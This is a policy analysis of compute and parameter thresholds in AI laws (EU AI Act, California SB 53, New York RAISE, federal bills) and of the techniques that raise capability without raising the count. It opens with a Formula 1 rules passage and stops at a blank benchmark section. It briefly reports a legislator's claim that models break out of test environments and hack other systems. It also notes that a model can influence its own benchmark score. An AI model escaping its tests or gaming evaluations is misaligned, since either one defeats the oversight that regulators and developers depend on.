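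Alpine's managing director, Steve Nielsen, made a related objection before the 2026 season. According to Phillips, he warned that changing the compression test would set a precedent for rewriting any rule whenever rivals disliked one team's interpretation. Alpine used Mercedes engines, so Nielsen was defending his own team's interests too. His point still has some force, because competitors who would gain from a rule change hold some of the votes needed to pass it.

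The argument from reliance is stronger when a team consulted the FIA first. Wolff maintained that the FIA had known about the Mercedes engine throughout its development, and the FIA's engineers had regarded mass dampers as legal for most of a year before they changed their minds. McLaren had a similar complaint in 1998 over the banning of its extra brake pedal, which let the driver brake one rear wheel to help turn the car. McLaren said the FIA's technical staff had earlier told it the system was legal. Ferrari and other rivals then got the pedal outlawed, and Phillips recalls that the teams using it had to remove it that same weekend. If the FIA can withdraw an approval so quickly, teams have less reason to show it their ideas, and it loses one of its better sources of information.

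A sudden rule change can also burden teams that played no part in finding the loophole. In 2026, Mercedes supplied engines to its own team, McLaren, Williams and Alpine, and the rules required it to give them all equal performance. A forced redesign would have meant new parts for four teams, or eight cars. The FIA seems to have accepted this kind of argument when it delayed the 2025 front-wing test.

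Waiting also hurts the other competitors. Rivals without the device lose races that nobody will rerun, and they spend money copying something the regulator intends to ban. Brawn had a double diffuser from the first race of 2009 and won both championships that year. Most teams built double diffusers during that season, and their work became useless at the end of 2010.

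## Which AI rules turn on a number, and what does each one count?

Most AI laws with a numerical threshold use training compute. Most of the American ones set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. The laws also differ in which operations they count and in whether exceeding the threshold is enough by itself for the law to apply, so one law can cover a model that another doesn't for reasons that have little to do with what the model can do.

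### The case for compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues. The government wanted to know about models that might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Compute suited this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

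Pistillo and colleagues begin their case with scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers use more compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The error falls fairly smoothly, but useful abilities can improve suddenly as compute grows. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Pistillo and colleagues treat such jumps as a reason to examine the largest models even when nobody has found a danger in them. Some researchers reply that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Pistillo and colleagues answer that such scoring is often appropriate, because the answer to a sum is either right or wrong.

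Compute is also easier to check than a model's abilities. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so an outsider could in principle compare a developer's reported compute with its invoices. Two evaluators testing the same model for dangerous skills, however, may choose different tests and disagree.

Finally, a high threshold exempts small developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, which is more than a university department would spend. As computing gets cheaper, small developers can more easily reach the threshold, which is why some legislators added a test of cost or revenue.

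Even supporters of compute thresholds wanted to limit their use. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in a 2024 paper that compute should be used as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, not to determine what safety measures a developer must take. Pistillo and colleagues reached much the same view.

### The case against

Dean Ball, a policy writer, made the opposing case in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional in spring 2024. American banking law regulates banks by size, and banks generally want to grow. But compute is a cost, so AI companies try to use less of it even without a law, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

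Ball thought regulators would then face a bad choice. If they kept raising the threshold, the law would cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they left it at 10²⁶, cheaper computing would eventually bring much of the industry under the law.

Ball cited a Cohere model that beat the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters, but this is weak evidence because a small model can still use a lot of training compute if its developer trains it on enough data. His main point has held up better. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, what took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in December 2026. Ball was less accurate about the effect of leaving the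 threshold unchanged. The more visible problem in 2026 was that most of Anthropic's new Claude models fell below it.

Sara Hooker, then at Cohere, published another critique in 2024, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support a fixed threshold. Where governments used thresholds anyway, she recommended adjusting them over time and combining compute with other measures of risk.

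Another objection is that compute thresholds can miss small, specialised models that are dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for poisons, it found tens of thousands of candidates within six hours. Executive Order 14110 tried to address this with a second threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But it is hard to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and some dangerous models may need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them.

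These writers disagreed less than their titles suggest. Ball accepted that governments could still use compute to decide who must report to them, and the state laws now mostly require reporting and disclosure. His objection is stronger against a law that would use the same threshold to decide who needs a licence.

### The instruments

| Instrument | Number | What it counts | Who must comply | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
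|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | All compute meant to improve the model before deployment, including synthetic data and fine-tuning | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | 10²³; one-third for modified models | The same total; for a modified model, the compute spent on the change | Providers of general-purpose models, and some companies that modify them | Explain which companies have duties under the Act | Non-binding guidance |
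| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for mainly biological data | Operations used in training | Companies developing such models | Report training plans, safety tests and security to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and $100 million; 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning | Training operations and their cost | Developers of models above both figures | Safety protocols, a means of full shutdown, yearly audits | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
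| California SB 53 | 10²⁶; $500 million yearly revenue for "large" developers | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Transparency reports and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶; $500 million yearly revenue | Largely as in SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
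| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶; $500 million yearly revenue | Largely as in SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Similar to SB 53, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Enacted; takes effect at the start of 2027 |

When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the earlier bill's 10²⁶ compute threshold. The new law dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the pre-training duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It also capped penalties at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 had tied them to the cost of the compute. Newsom's objection applies to SB 53 too, but a mistake about which models the law should cover now costs a developer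 less.

The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, but the final version uses California's revenue test. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* counted three states with frontier AI laws in place, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats their definitions as a common framework. A developer can therefore do most of its counting once for all three states.

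### What goes into the total

Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, although the Commission's guidelines have since described two ways to estimate it.

One method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the average share of that speed they achieved, and the length of the run. With 20,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations per second and run at 40% of that speed, a developer would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. Including the share achieved, which Formula 1's old formula left out, is fairer, but that figure comes from the developer's own records. If the true share were 35%, the total would be an eighth lower.

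The other method multiplies the model's number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it is trained on, then by six. This gives the approximate total for the most common designs. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

The laws also count different parts of training. Researchers' figures for a model's training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run. California's SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU also adds the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another AI model. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 10²⁵ to generate data, the usual research figure would be 8 × 10²⁵. On the wording of SB 53, the total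 is 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under that law's threshold of 10²⁶, unless the synthetic data counts as part of the original run. By the EU's method, it is 1.05 × 10²⁶. The EU's threshold is low enough that the model would exceed it on any of these counts, but a law that combined California's threshold with the EU's method would be stricter than California's.

### Who counts when a second company changes the model?

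Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the change uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. If the company can't find out the original figure, it compares its own compute with a third of the relevant threshold instead. SB 1047 used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for the same purpose.

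SB 53, as published by the California Department of Technology, defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Because intended use counts, the law covers a company when it starts a large run, before it has passed the threshold. The definition also protects a small firm that fine-tunes a very large model, since the firm did not perform most of the operations itself.

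The same wording seems to leave a gap. If one company used 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and an unrelated company used another 6 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, training the finished model would have taken more than 10²⁶ operations, but neither company would have used that many. A court might treat close partners as one developer, but on the text alone there could be a frontier model without a frontier developer, much as the double diffuser had an upper tier that the floor rules did not cover.

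### A fixed line and a presumption

SB 53 makes the number part of its definition of a frontier model, so the law covers a model that used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations but not one that used 9 × 10²⁵, whatever the developer or California can prove about how dangerous either model is. Executive Order 14110 worked the same way while it was in force.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is an exception and does not pose a systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties for models with systemic risk apply.

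The Commission can also designate a model that was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, test results, the number of users and the model's reach in the European market. The Act presumes a wide reach once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

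California uses only a numeric rule, while the EU backs its numeric rule with a broader standard, much as the FIA does with wings. The EU's approach is better suited to a proxy that is becoming less accurate, but it needs an active regulator. A strong model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP has no systemic-risk duties until the Commission notices it, gathers evidence and decides that they apply. California's threshold is easier to apply and easier for developers to plan around, but no official can correct it in an individual case.

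The 10²³ figure in the Commission's guidelines is weaker still. It is a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose, and it applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above it may still be too narrow to qualify, for example if it can only transcribe speech. Like an FIA technical directive, the guidelines explain how the regulator reads the law, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

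### The federal bills

None of the frontier AI bills before Congress had become law by early December 2026. Most of the earlier ones copied the 10²⁶ threshold. It appears in a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, and in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026. The draft also applies a minimum-revenue test to every frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, whereas the states apply one only to large developers.

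The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, combines a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with two financial tests. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The figures for a very large developer are $5 billion and $10 billion, and it would also need an assessment by a licensed outside body. A company with $100 million a year in sales and a billion-dollar training budget would count as large under this bill but not under SB 53. A laboratory that spent billions but had no revenue would not count as large under either.

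Like SB 53, the bill adds compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total. It also adds compute from any other "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. Such changes may require no training, so it is unclear what compute the phrase would add.

A revised FRONTIER Act followed in November, with a new category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Two more proposals came soon after. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

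Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the target in words, as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The SAFE AI Act's sponsors did the same for their bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to "frontier labs" and "frontier models" and gives no figure. Jacobs said that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and that the bill would adapt as the technology changed. A description in words won't go out of date as quickly as 10²⁶, but a company near the frontier would need a more exact definition to know whether it had to comply.

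## How can a model become more capable without a higher FLOP count?

A FLOP count measures how much arithmetic went into training a model, but the same amount of arithmetic can produce models of very different capability. A developer can make a model more capable without raising the count by building on an existing model, training on a stronger model's answers, letting the finished model work longer on each question, or finding a better algorithm.

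*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that save training compute: fine-tuning, model reuse, model expansion and extra inference compute. Its analysis of US rules concerns Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked, so some of the gaps it identifies have closed. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure compute savings.

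### The standard estimate

As a formula, the estimate from parameters and tokens described earlier is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

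The European Commission's guidelines (2025) give this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters, called the active parameters. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters. A developer can therefore make such a model several times larger without raising its FLOP count, as long as the number of active parameters stays the same.

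For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is 4% below California's threshold of 10²⁶ and nearly ten times the European threshold of 10²⁵.

Now suppose the developer spends another 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The total rises to 1.06 × 10²⁶, which is above California's threshold. Pretraining alone was below it, but SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

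A gap of 4% is also smaller than the likely error. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider honestly reports 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶. A provider could also misreport its figure deliberately, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no regime it examined had an independent technical way to verify what developers report.

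### What counts as training?

The table compares how SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines treat each kind of work.

| Operations spent on | SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| The same developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Earlier training of weights (parameter values) built into the new model | Probably counted | Counted |
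| Generating training data that stays private | Not mentioned | Counted, including discarded data |
| Generating training data that is public | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Training a separate model whose outputs the new one learns from | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Answering users | Not counted | Not counted |

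The compute used in reinforcement learning is awkward to count because much of it goes to running the model rather than adjusting it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, breaks down the cost of a $2.6 million run. Generating the model's attempts at the tasks accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating its parameters for 43.5%, and grading the attempts for 12.7%.

If the 10²⁵ operations in the example divided the same way and only the updates counted, the total would be 1.0035 × 10²⁶, barely over California's threshold. This estimate is rough because a chip usually does less arithmetic per hour when it generates text than when it trains, so cost isn't exactly proportional to operations.

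Under the Commission's general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which would include the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. The guidelines exempt the training of a scoring model but don't mention the compute used to run one. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning but doesn't distinguish between its parts. A law could make the scope explicit by counting "all operations performed during reinforcement learning, including generating and grading attempts".

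### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a developer could take a model just under a threshold and improve it with a second round of training, also under the threshold. Executive Order 14110 didn't specify whether the compute from the two rounds should be added together.

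Under one proposal, regulators would count fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. The proposal leaves out smaller amounts because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining and is very common. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

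The 15% figure comes from a 2022 study of how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows. That error varied randomly by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos took 2% as the smallest fall they could confidently call an improvement. Under the study's scaling law, a 2% fall takes 14.4% more compute. But this calculation assumes more training of the ordinary kind, and a well-chosen set of tasks can teach a model far more per operation. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

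Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have made the 15% figure look much too high. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach an early one, R1-Zero, to reason. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), that stage took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, so a 15% rule would not have applied to it.

Developers have since used much more compute for this stage. The same paper reports that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, with a similar jump between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with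 680 million. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so the trend may not hold for them. If the 28% share did apply, the developer in the example would add 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations to its 9.6 × 10²⁵ of pretraining.

Reinforcement learning can produce large gains without changing a model's pretraining FLOP count. During its reinforcement learning run, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on a coding benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

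California's SB 53 and the EU's rules already close this gap by counting a developer's own later training in full. An exemption for anything under 15% would partly reopen it. A federal law could avoid the problem by copying SB 53's list of later stages instead of counting only "training".

### Fine-tuning another company's model

Compute is harder to count when a different company does the second round of training. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, interprets SB 53 as probably requiring a company that fine-tunes a downloadable model to include the compute used to train the original. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, but it might be unable to tell because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen.

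The definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite reading, because it counts only the company's own computing. Under that reading, the definition wouldn't cover Airbnb, but it also wouldn't cover a company that turns someone else's model into a product near the frontier. Curl suggests counting cumulative computing and limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. Officials would still have to define "substantial", but this would distinguish Airbnb from Google better than either reading of the current text.

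The EU's one-third test for modified models leaves a different gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10²⁴ more. The total, 1.05 × 10²⁵, is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. But the first company stayed below that threshold, and the second used only 31% as much compute as the first. Neither clearly has a duty to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

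The European Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more operations on a larger model, so a fixed number would have been harder on companies that modify large models. The Commission could keep the fraction and add that a company also becomes the provider if its change "takes the cumulative total past 10²⁵". The clause would need to set a minimum size for the change, so that a hobbyist who made a trivial change to a model just below the line did not become its provider. The original developer would also have to tell later developers its total.

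### Distillation and other reuse

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. In related methods, which Pistillo and Villalobos call kickstarting and reincarnation, a trained agent helps a new one learn by trial and error. They estimate that distillation and these related methods can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten.

The tenfold figure combines measurements of different things:

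- Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but that is a saving in size.
- A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.
- Reincarnated agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match an earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

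The most relevant comparison is probably between distilled and ordinary models that perform equally well. In the data that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, so the tenfold figure is better treated as an upper estimate than a typical one. The saving also excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A company that trains both models uses more compute than if it had trained only the teacher, but the student on its own may fall below a threshold.

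When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, neither American nor European rules addressed distillation. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 now exempt the compute used to train the teacher, but they count the operations it performs to generate private training data. If a teacher with 400 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a 50-billion-parameter student on those tokens takes another 3 × 10²⁴. The student's total is then 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the European threshold, although its own training accounts for little more than a quarter of that. If the teacher had generated only a tenth of the student's training tokens, the total would be 3.8 × 10²⁴.

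When one company makes both models, a second passage in the guidelines may matter more. In it, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from a large pretraining run as the same model, and names distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. On that reading, a student could be classified the same way as its teacher, whatever its own FLOP count. The Commission doesn't explain how this fits with the exemption for the teacher's training.

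Pistillo and Villalobos also consider a teacher model that its developer never releases. Under SB 53, a company that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model. But the duties that apply to each frontier model would not extend to a student model below the threshold. In the EU, a model used only inside a company still counts as on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. Generating the training data for a commercial model might qualify.

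They suggest that a law could either cover any student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold or set a threshold ten times lower for reused models. The first option would cover even a tiny model that a company distilled only to sort its email. The second would write one of the paper's least certain figures into law. Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute, but concedes that it would be hard to trace. A narrower clause could add the teacher's compute only when the same company or an affiliate trained both models and the student is itself general-purpose. The company would then already have the figures.

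Synthetic data raises a similar problem even when no student model is being trained to match a teacher. The Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. But it exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, on the grounds that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for a company that collects text from the web, but a company that generated the data itself knows where it came from. Under the current wording, such a company could apparently leave the compute out of its total by publishing the data. Few may want to, since their rivals could then use it. The Commission could prevent this by counting data that the provider generated "whether or not it has published them". In California, adding "generating training data" to the list in SB 53 would make clear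 that this compute counts.

### Growing a larger model from a smaller one

In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. The enlarged model learns faster than a new one of the same size because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces the compute needed by 20% to 76%, or by a factor of 1.25 to about 4.

The highest figure comes from DeiT-B, an image model. The same method saved 39% on one small language model and 60% on another. The studies date from 2022 to 2024 and cover models far smaller than those near today's thresholds, where the saving could be quite different.

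Enlarging a trained model raises the question of whether both stages of training count toward a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enlarges it and trains it further with another 9 × 10²⁵. Each stage is below 10²⁶, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The Commission's guidelines require the provider to add the two, because they count the compute used to train any reused or merged weights. SB 53 should have the same result, since it counts compute used for material modifications and enlarging a model is surely one.

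The second problem is that the total itself may be low for a model that capable, and no law in force deals with this. If expansion halves the compute required, a model grown with 6 × 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10²⁵ in the United States and 5 × 10²⁴ in the EU, or to 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁴ for extra caution.

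A separate threshold for each technique would be hard to maintain because regulators would have to work out which techniques a developer had used and keep estimating how much compute each one saved. A single lower threshold would cover the same models without that work, though it would also cover some weaker ones.

### More computation for each answer

A developer can also use more inference compute on each answer. The simplest method is to have the model produce many answers and select the best. Reasoning models use the extra compute within a single answer by writing out a long chain of steps.

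Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, the gains usually level off, but in mathematics and coding they continue, and 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. On one coding benchmark, generating answers with 1,000 times more compute improved results as much as increasing training compute more than a hundredfold. Such results depend on being able to recognise the right answer, which is easier for a computer program than for a business plan.

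On these figures, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform some tasks like one trained with 10²⁶. The cost is a serious limitation, and Pistillo and Villalobos thought it might make the technique less of a concern. If an ordinary answer cost one cent, an answer with 1,000 times the compute would cost $10. That is too much per answer for a free chatbot, but very little for someone looking for a flaw in a bank's software.

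Reasoning models have since made heavy inference common in AI products. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the source of capability gains is shifting from training to deployment. Besides longer reasoning, Ansari points to agent software that gives a model tools and lasting memory, which can make a modest model powerful without further training.

No threshold in force counts the compute a model uses to answer people. Ansari found that neither the EU AI Act nor the British code of practice on frontier AI addresses it, and California counts only the compute used to train or change the model. Under the European Commission's general rule, the compute a model uses to attempt a coding problem counts if the developer then trains on the attempt, but not if the model makes the same attempt for a customer.

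Pistillo and Villalobos would convert extra inference into an equivalent amount of training. In an example like theirs, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations normally uses about 10¹¹ to answer a request. If the developer raised that to 10¹⁴, a regulator would treat the model as if it had used 10²⁶ in training. But the conversion rate varies by task, as they acknowledge, so a model might cross the threshold for coding but not for translation. The developer of a downloadable model also can't control how much compute other people use to run it.

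Adjusting the tests may be more practical. In *AI #172*, the blogger thezvi endorsed a proposal that companies' safety frameworks take account of inference compute and that evaluators test each model at several inference budgets. The blogger also thinks a company should publish a new safety report if it later releases a version that uses far more compute than it originally tested. A law could require developers to test a model "at the largest inference budget offered to users". That would improve the testing of models the law already covers, but the law would still not cover a model below the training threshold unless a regulator could designate it, as the Commission can.

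### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips can represent a number with 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer. Using fewer bits makes each operation less exact but cheaper, and lets a developer do more of them in the same time.

Training at low precision doesn't create much of a gap, because the laws count operations the same way at any precision. The Commission's guidelines require providers to count all operations equally. In the formula above, P and D are the same whether the developer trains with 16 bits or 8. Low precision makes it cheaper to reach a threshold, which brings more developers under the law.

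The AI Act still has a small gap. It sets its threshold in "floating point operations", so on a literal reading it excludes integer arithmetic. The EU could close the gap by adopting SB 53's wording, "integer or floating-point operations". The gap would matter only if developers began to do much of their training with integers.

### Better algorithms

Developers can also get more capability from the same FLOP count by finding better ways to train a model, usually to save money rather than to avoid a law. The formula includes the number of parameters and tokens but not the quality of the data, the model's architecture or the quality of the training method. In reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that performance levels off as compute grows, and that some methods level off higher than others, so a developer with a poor method eventually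 can't catch up just by using more compute.

Algorithmic progress can save at least as much compute as the techniques above. If, as estimated earlier, the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, a developer could match the 9.6 × 10²⁵ example with 10²⁵ operations after about two and a half years. Ordinary research would then produce the same tenfold saving that Pistillo and Villalobos give as the upper figure for model reuse. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs.

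The Commission exempts compute that helps a model only through what people learn from it, such as compute used in experiments that lead to a more efficient training technique. A company might therefore use 10²⁶ operations on experiments and 2 × 10²⁵ on the final model, and count only the final model's. The exemption is sensible, because one discovery may improve dozens of later models and nobody could say how much of the compute behind it belonged to each.

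According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an early draft of California's SB 1047 covered models whose developers could reasonably expect them to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations "in 2024". This would have covered efficient models regardless of how their developers had saved compute, but the final bill dropped it. Developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and compute thresholds are meant to avoid that uncertainty. The draft's standard would also have covered smaller training runs each year. With the compute needed for a given level of performance halving every nine months, it would by now cover models trained with roughly 10²⁵ operations, about the threshold that Anthropic now recommends.

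## Would parameter counts or benchmark scores be harder to get around?

A parameter count would be easier to get around than a measure of training compute, because developers already build strong models with fewer parameters to save money. A benchmark score, which is a model's result on a standard set of tasks, is closer to what regulators care about. But the score depends on who runs the test and how, and the developer, or even the model, can influence it. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as another measure, and Anthropic published its objections twelve days later.

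### Parameter counts

One advantage of parameter counts over compute is that anyone who downloads a model can check them, whereas outsiders usually have to trust the developer's figure for training compute. A recital in the EU's AI Act already uses a parameter count, suggesting that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data are general enough to qualify as general-purpose.

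The parameter count is ambiguous for a mixture of experts, because a law could count all of the model's parameters or only the active ones. V3, a mixture of experts that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Meta's Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion. A cap of 500 billion total parameters would forbid DeepSeek's model and allow Meta's, while a cap of 100 billion active parameters would do the reverse. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most of its tests, so the cap on active parameters would allow the stronger model.

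A developer can stay under either cap by training a smaller model on more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for the prediction error of a language model with P parameters and D training tokens:

Error = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Suppose a law capped models at 100 billion parameters, and two companies trained these models:

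| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 120 billion | 60 billion |
| Training tokens | 600 billion | 12 trillion |
| Training compute | 4.3 × 10²³ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Predicted error | 1.97 | 1.87 |
| Within the cap? | No | Yes |

The cap forbids the weaker model and allows the stronger one, whereas a compute threshold would rank the two correctly. Model A would need about ten times as much training data to match Model B. Other researchers later disputed the formula's constants, but Model B still has the lower error with their corrected values.

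Companies have a commercial reason to build models like B, since smaller models cost less to run. The blogger tmychow estimates in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that models from mid-2024 such as GPT-4o were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4 and performed at least as well. Size and data together don't determine how capable a model is either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

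A developer can also use the same parameters more than once. Google's ALBERT, a language model from 2019, used the same parameters in every layer, which cut the count from 89 million to 12 million with a modest loss of accuracy.

Finally, a company could combine several models, each below the cap. In 2024 researchers at Together AI had a group of open models draft answers, read each other's drafts and write a final version. The group scored 65.1% on a test of answer quality, against 57.5% for GPT-4o, though another AI model judged the answers and its biases may explain part of the margin. A law that capped each model separately would not restrict such a group. Regulators could add up the parameters of everything sold as one product, but they would then need to define a product, and a company might sell access to the models separately and let customers combine them.

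### Benchmark scores

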